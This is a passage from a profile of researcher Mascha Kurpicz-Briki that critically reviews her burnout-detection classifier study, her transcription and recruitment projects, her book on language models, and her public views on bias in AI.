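Two years later, her group began that check in German. For *Using Natural Language Processing to find Indication for Burnout with Text Classification*, Kurpicz-Briki, Merhbene and colleagues (2024) ran an anonymous survey in German-speaking Switzerland. Seventeen people answered four open questions about how they felt and filled in the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, an established questionnaire. After removing two empty answers, the researchers had 66 texts and labelled each with its writer's questionnaire result. They used three published thresholds for burnout, which classed four, two and seven of the 17 people as burnt out.

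They then trained a German BERT model on four sets of text. The first contained 697 testimonials, mostly from websites, blogs and YouTube. The second contained 508 phrases for burnout symptoms and 508 opposites, which a native speaker wrote or adapted from the clinical literature. The third contained almost 4,000 sentences that GPT-3.5 generated from these phrases. The fourth combined the testimonials with the generated sentences.

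On held-out testimonials, the first classifier reached an F1 of about 0.85. On the survey answers it did far worse:

| Training text | F1, first threshold | F1, second threshold | F1, third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online testimonials | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Symptom phrases | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Generated sentences | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Testimonials and generated sentences | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
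| No classifier, every text labelled "burnout" | about 0.38 | about 0.21 | about 0.58 |

The last row is calculated from the number of people above each threshold, assuming that F1 refers to the burnout group, as is usual. The classifier trained on testimonials did worse than the crude rule in that row at all three thresholds, while the combined classifier did better at two and worse at the third. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues wrote in their abstract that models trained on their new data "perform well in real-world applications", but in the discussion they called the performance "moderate", which fits the figures better.

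Even "moderate" rests on very little evidence, since all the burnout texts at the second threshold came from two people. The labels are also crude because they describe people rather than texts, and someone with burnout may write an answer that gives no hint of it. The drop from 0.85 is still a useful warning, since much research on language and mental health relies on programs trained and tested only on social media.

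The group also showed four of the texts, with the classifier's labels, to a panel of mental health experts. The experts all rejected the label "burnout" for someone who had felt lonely over a weekend. In another case, they all agreed with the classifier that there was no burnout, although the writer had scored above two of the three questionnaire thresholds. They explained that the text didn't mention work, and burnout is by definition related to work. They also found it hard to distinguish burnout from depression, and pointed out that one text records only one moment.

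### Clinical text and home care

The four-year project MentalWords is meant to supply the missing clinical data. Kurpicz-Briki leads it with Thomas Müller, medical director of the Meiringen private clinic, working with Christoph Golz of BFH's health school. According to SocietyByte's *Project MentalWords* (2025), they plan to compare the language of patients with burnout, depression and anxiety with that of healthy people. They first need a way to collect text without adding much work for the clinic. The October 2025 announcement contained no results.

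She has also worked on software that could write up nurses' spoken notes. Home-care nurses in Switzerland often speak dialect but document their visits in standard German, so the software has to translate as well as transcribe. The notes also contain medical terms and private information. For *Local Transcription Models in Home Care Nursing in Switzerland* (2024), she and her colleagues assessed several tools and tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on different varieties of German. This case study examined transcription, and a different design would be needed to find out whether nurses gain time for patients. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues timed nurses in German long-term care before and after they got such an assistant. Katja Schwabe works for voize, the company that makes the assistant.

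### Augmented intelligence in practice

All these projects follow the principle that software should support human judgement, but they divide the work differently:

| Case | Software supplies | Person decides | Researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sourcing | search results | whom to contact | recruiters' experiences, and output for men and women |
| Case-based engine | a proposed category and its certainty | whether to accept the proposal | workshop participants' views |
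| Burnout detection | a label, with the words that influenced it | diagnosis and treatment | agreement with hand-made labels, questionnaires and experts |
| Home-care transcription | a draft of the notes | what goes into the record | transcription tools |

None of the studies measured whether people made better decisions with the software. One way to test this would be to have recruiters assess similar applications with and without the engine and compare their choices.

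In active sourcing, a person can make the final decision and still have limited control. A manager sets the requirements, a recruiter uses the tool to draw up a longlist, and the two discuss it before anyone contacts a candidate. Straub called this process "human-centered". But the manager and recruiter only discuss people the search found. If the tool misses a suitable woman because her profile lacks a keyword, neither of them can correct the mistake.

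People may also accept a computer's suggestion too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. The burnout panel is the only part of this work that comes close to testing it. The experts unanimously rejected one label, so they did not simply defer to the classifier. However, the researchers had asked them to judge the labels, and a busy clinician might be less critical. No second panel read the texts without labels, so the classifier's influence could partly explain the experts' agreement in the other three cases.

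Kurpicz-Briki responds to such risks by testing the models and training the people who use them. In BFH's *Active sourcing remains human-centered* (2025), she said her group checks whether models favour certain profiles and offers courses to make personnel staff aware of the drawbacks. She also told SocietyByte that the group helps companies define suitable processes. The BIAS partners had given a first round of training in all their countries by April 2025. Neither she nor the partners have published evidence that trained recruiters are better at spotting a biased suggestion.

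## Her book on chatbots and her public views

Kurpicz-Briki's courses for personnel staff reach a fairly small audience. She has tried to reach a larger one through a book, articles, talks and interviews, most of them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### *More than a Chatbot*

Springer published Kurpicz-Briki's *More than a Chatbot: Language Models Demystified* in December 2023. She wrote it for people without a technical background who had wondered how ChatGPT or Google's Bard (now Gemini) works, and she wanted them to be able to join public discussions of the technology with confidence. The 128-page book keeps mathematics to a minimum. A German edition, *Mehr als ein Chatbot*, followed in November 2024.

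Kurpicz-Briki begins the book with machine learning and the processing of written language. The remaining chapters are about truth and falsehood, stereotypes, the future of people and language models, and whether chatbots have emotions.

James Tyrrell recommended the book in *Demystifying language models*, a review TechHQ published on 20 December 2023. He mostly summarises it and offers no criticism, so the review is a better guide to the book's contents than to its quality.

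According to Tyrrell, Kurpicz-Briki starts with word embeddings and builds up to self-attention, the main mechanism in the models behind ChatGPT. As the program processes a word, it gives a weight to each word it can see and mixes their vectors in those proportions:

new vector = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where each v is a vector computed from one word and the weights a add up to 1. Her example is the sentence "There is a field of strawberries, and it is so beautiful!" A large weight on "field" when the program reaches "it" preserves the link between the two words. The same mechanism produces the context-dependent vectors of BERT and later models. To write an answer, a chatbot calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

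This explanation still holds in late 2026. Most language models use self-attention, and their training begins with predicting text, though prediction explains less of what they do than it once did. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, as OpenAI did for the first ChatGPT, and increasingly on mathematical and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. The book also covers training by filling in hidden words, which describes BERT's training better than that of today's chatbots.

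Prediction also helps explain why chatbots make false statements, the subject of the fifth chapter. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. If the program draws the next word at random in these proportions, three answers in ten will name Sydney, and they will read as smoothly as the correct ones. In 2022, chatbots usually relied only on their training. Many can now search the web or run a calculation before they answer, which prevents some errors, but they can still pick a bad source or misread a good one.

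The chapter on emotions deals with a question that has become more pressing. In an interview that predates ChatGPT, Kurpicz-Briki told Back that software could tell positive reviews from negative ones but had much more trouble with satire, humour, or an angry or anxious undertone. Unlike those older systems, current chatbots respond to a user's mood, often in emotional language. For *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) held twelve conversations each with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude to study how they express empathy, including when they write as if they had feelings.

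Such replies are poor evidence of feelings, because the training text is full of people describing their own. In *Do Chatbots Have Emotions?*, Glassner answers with a flat "No". He adds that the technical paper on Claude that set off headlines about chatbot emotions contains no claim that chatbots have them. A chatbot's denial is also poor evidence. When Kurpicz-Briki asked ChatGPT in 2022 to rate how positive a sentence was, it replied that it could not "perceive or understand emotions", though models can now easily rate sentences this way.

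She also applies to chatbots the "uncanny valley", an idea from robotics that people accept machines more readily when they are clearly distinguishable from humans. The emotional replies that Oliver studied suggest that developers have not responded by making chatbots sound less human.

She warns that existing methods for dealing with stereotypes find one specific bias and at best reduce it, but "do not solve the problem as a whole". A developer may think a bias is gone until someone words the question differently. Her warning still applies. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) write in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* that biases often persist in models despite safeguards. The chapter also covers the environmental cost of language models and the working conditions of people who help train them.

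### Sixteen names and a technology company

The stereotypes chapter reuses *Hi ChatGPT, are you biased?* (2022), an article Kurpicz-Briki wrote for SocietyByte, BFH's online magazine. She first asked ChatGPT whether it was biased, and it replied that it was "a neutral tool". It also declined to complete the sentence "Women are", and when asked which countries have good software developers, it said they can come from any country. She argued that such answers are quick fixes that cover the obvious questions but leave the underlying model unchanged.

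Her next prompt was less direct. She asked for a short story about the working day of a 24-year-old in New Jersey who works for a technology company, and changed only the first name. On 8 December 2022, ChatGPT gave the characters these jobs:

| Names | Jobs in the stories |
|---|---|
| Eight men's names | software developer, software engineer, technical support specialist, data analyst, product manager, user experience designer, network administrator, project manager |
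| Eight women's names | marketing specialist, quality assurance specialist, project manager, content writer, graphic designer, human resource specialist, customer service representative, product manager |

The characters' evenings hardly differed. Both groups went to the gym, the library, the park or an art museum and then met friends.

Kurpicz-Briki called this a first experiment without a statistical test, but also "a strong indication" of the model's view of the world. One job per name is too little data to support the second description. If software, technical support, data, network and quality assurance jobs count as technical, five of the eight men and one of the eight women have technical jobs. If the 16 jobs were shuffled randomly among the names, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 12% of the time. Several stories per name would have given a much clearer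 answer.

ChatGPT's description of itself as neutral was nevertheless wrong. OpenAI now says in a help page, *Is ChatGPT biased?*, that ChatGPT is "not free from biases and stereotypes". According to the page, the model leans towards Western views, works best in English, and has some safeguards that OpenAI tested only in English. This supports Kurpicz-Briki's case for testing other languages separately.

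### Explaining bias to the public

In March 2023 she discussed AI in public administration and the courts on a BFH podcast with Matthias Stürmer, who heads the university's Institute Public Sector Transformation. In SocietyByte's shortened text of the conversation, *We need to remove bias from language models*, she explains that the models absorb stereotypes because society wrote their training data. She said the easiest remedy would be for people to stop repeating stereotypes, but that this cannot happen overnight. She had also noticed that bias in ChatGPT was becoming harder to detect because the system now often avoided answering. Her group later had the same difficulty with GPT-5, which answered neither yes nor no to many of the group's prompts.

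Most of the discussion of courts came from Stürmer. His team was building a language model for legal texts in German, French and Italian, partly to help the Federal Supreme Court remove identifying details from its published rulings. He also wanted Switzerland to depend less on American and Chinese models. When he suggested using the technology to simplify legal language, Kurpicz-Briki called it "a very nice example" of how language models can support inclusion.

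She gave a fuller explanation in *Gesellschaftliche Stereotype in Sprachmodellen* ("Social stereotypes in language models"; Kurpicz-Briki, 2024), an article for *Frauenfragen*, the journal of the Swiss Federal Commission for Women's Issues. Her example was machine translation. The English word "student" does not reveal a person's sex, but German has a masculine and a feminine form, so a tool that shows only one translation has to pick one. A well-known tool made "the smart student" masculine and "the ugly student" feminine. It also made "I am a professor" masculine and "I am a medical assistant" feminine. She did not name the tool, and she chose the sentences as illustrations, so they don't show how often the tool follows this pattern.

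In *Potenziale und Diskriminierungsrisiken in KI-Anwendungen*, her slides for a talk on the potential and risks of AI, Kurpicz-Briki compares traditional software to a recipe, in which ingredients and specific instructions give a result. In machine learning, the computer learns from examples instead, so it can acquire preferences that nobody programmed. Her *Frauenfragen* article describes a large American technology company whose recruitment software learned to prefer men because men had submitted most of the earlier applications.

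Removing names and sex from applications does not solve the problem, she explained, because a model may connect apparently harmless words with one sex, as her group's German tests had found for hobbies. She acknowledged that researchers had not yet solved the problem, and advised organisations to consider it when they plan, develop, buy and use AI. For sensitive uses she favoured augmented intelligence, the subject of an article she had written in April 2021, *Is Augmented Intelligence the AI of the future?*

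### Neutrality and diverse teams

In March 2026 Kurpicz-Briki told SocietyByte that data-driven AI systems "are not neutral" and that their biases are a key risk current AI poses to society. She named a lack of diversity in data and development teams as one cause. According to figures she cited, women hold about 20% to 30% of AI jobs worldwide and make up around a quarter of the Swiss technology workforce. Their share of Swiss apprenticeships in information and communication technology has stayed at about 16% for years.

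Her argument for diverse teams starts from the claim that AI systems can reproduce society's biases. The tests of embeddings and language models support this claim well, but they provide less evidence of harm in actual use.

She then claims that developers tend to overlook unfairness that does not affect them. She told Back that her group sees this "very often". Roger Søraa, who leads the BIAS project, expressed a similar view when she interviewed him in 2024, saying in *On the blind spots of AI* that the biggest dangers lie where people don't realise that discrimination is happening. Both were speaking from experience and gave no measurements.

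From this she concludes that a team of men and women of different origins is more likely to ask whether its software is fair. Her own research gives some indirect support, since outside specialists helped her group find word lists that revealed bias in German models. But those specialists brought different professional knowledge, which is not the same as being of a different sex or origin.

A field experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), tested this more directly, with mixed results. About 400 AI engineers, randomly assigned to different conditions, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores. Biased predictions came mainly from biased training data, and the researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors,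 so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. Because the engineers worked separately, the experiment could not show whether a mixed team would have raised more questions in discussion.

The argument also depends on the team being able to fix the problems it notices. Kurpicz-Briki's other writing gives reason to doubt this, because she says that training texts are too large to check by hand and that current methods remove only specific biases. A diverse team that builds on an existing language model inherits that model's stereotypes, though it could still choose better tests, change how the software uses the model, or decide not to use the model for a particular purpose.

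She qualified this argument in the earlier interview, telling Back that diverse teams certainly help but that smaller companies would realistically struggle to form them. She considered it much more important for developers to be aware of the problem. She said they should ask where else people might use their software, for instance in another country or culture, and what would follow. She did not repeat this qualification in 2026, but she extended her call for different perspectives to the people who buy and deploy AI, which is useful because many organisations use models they did not build. She wants more women in the field not only to make software fairer but also because she finds the work exciting and thinks women are missing out.

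### Regulation and larger risks

She comes closest to a position on regulation in the interview with Back as well. She said that AI needs basic standards, and that they must be applicable worldwide because cultures define fairness differently. Those two aims are hard to reconcile, because a standard that prescribes one meaning of fairness will not suit every culture, and one that leaves the meaning open may require very little. She did not say whether the standards should be law or who should enforce them.

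She wanted the strictest scrutiny for decisions about people, resources and inclusion in society, because software that judges people causes far more problems than software that sorts screws. The EU's AI Act similarly places stricter duties on uses such as recruitment, but she was not commenting on the Act.

BFH's web page *What if robots take over the world?* (2023) introduces Kurpicz-Briki as an AI expert and refers readers to her articles in SocietyByte. The headline is the university's and the page contains no statement by her, so it doesn't show that she has spoken about machines escaping human control. Her *Three facets of the humane digital transformation* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2023), published six days earlier, cites reports on Kenyan workers who helped to make ChatGPT safer and on Amazon's recruitment software, along with her own work on bias. According to SocietyByte's *Entries by Mascha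 Kurpicz-Briki*, she has also written about AI as a threat in films, as one of several common ways films portray it.

In the conversation with Back, Graf predicted that people would still be unable to build a true artificial intelligence decades from now. Kurpicz-Briki said only that it was debatable whether existing methods were intelligent and that "AI" had no clear definition.

In that conversation, the podcast text, the *Frauenfragen* article and the 2026 interview, she does not comment on loss of human control, extreme risks such as human extinction, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. We can't infer her views on these questions from her concern about bias in current AI, because someone with that concern could either fear more powerful systems or think such fears are exaggerated.
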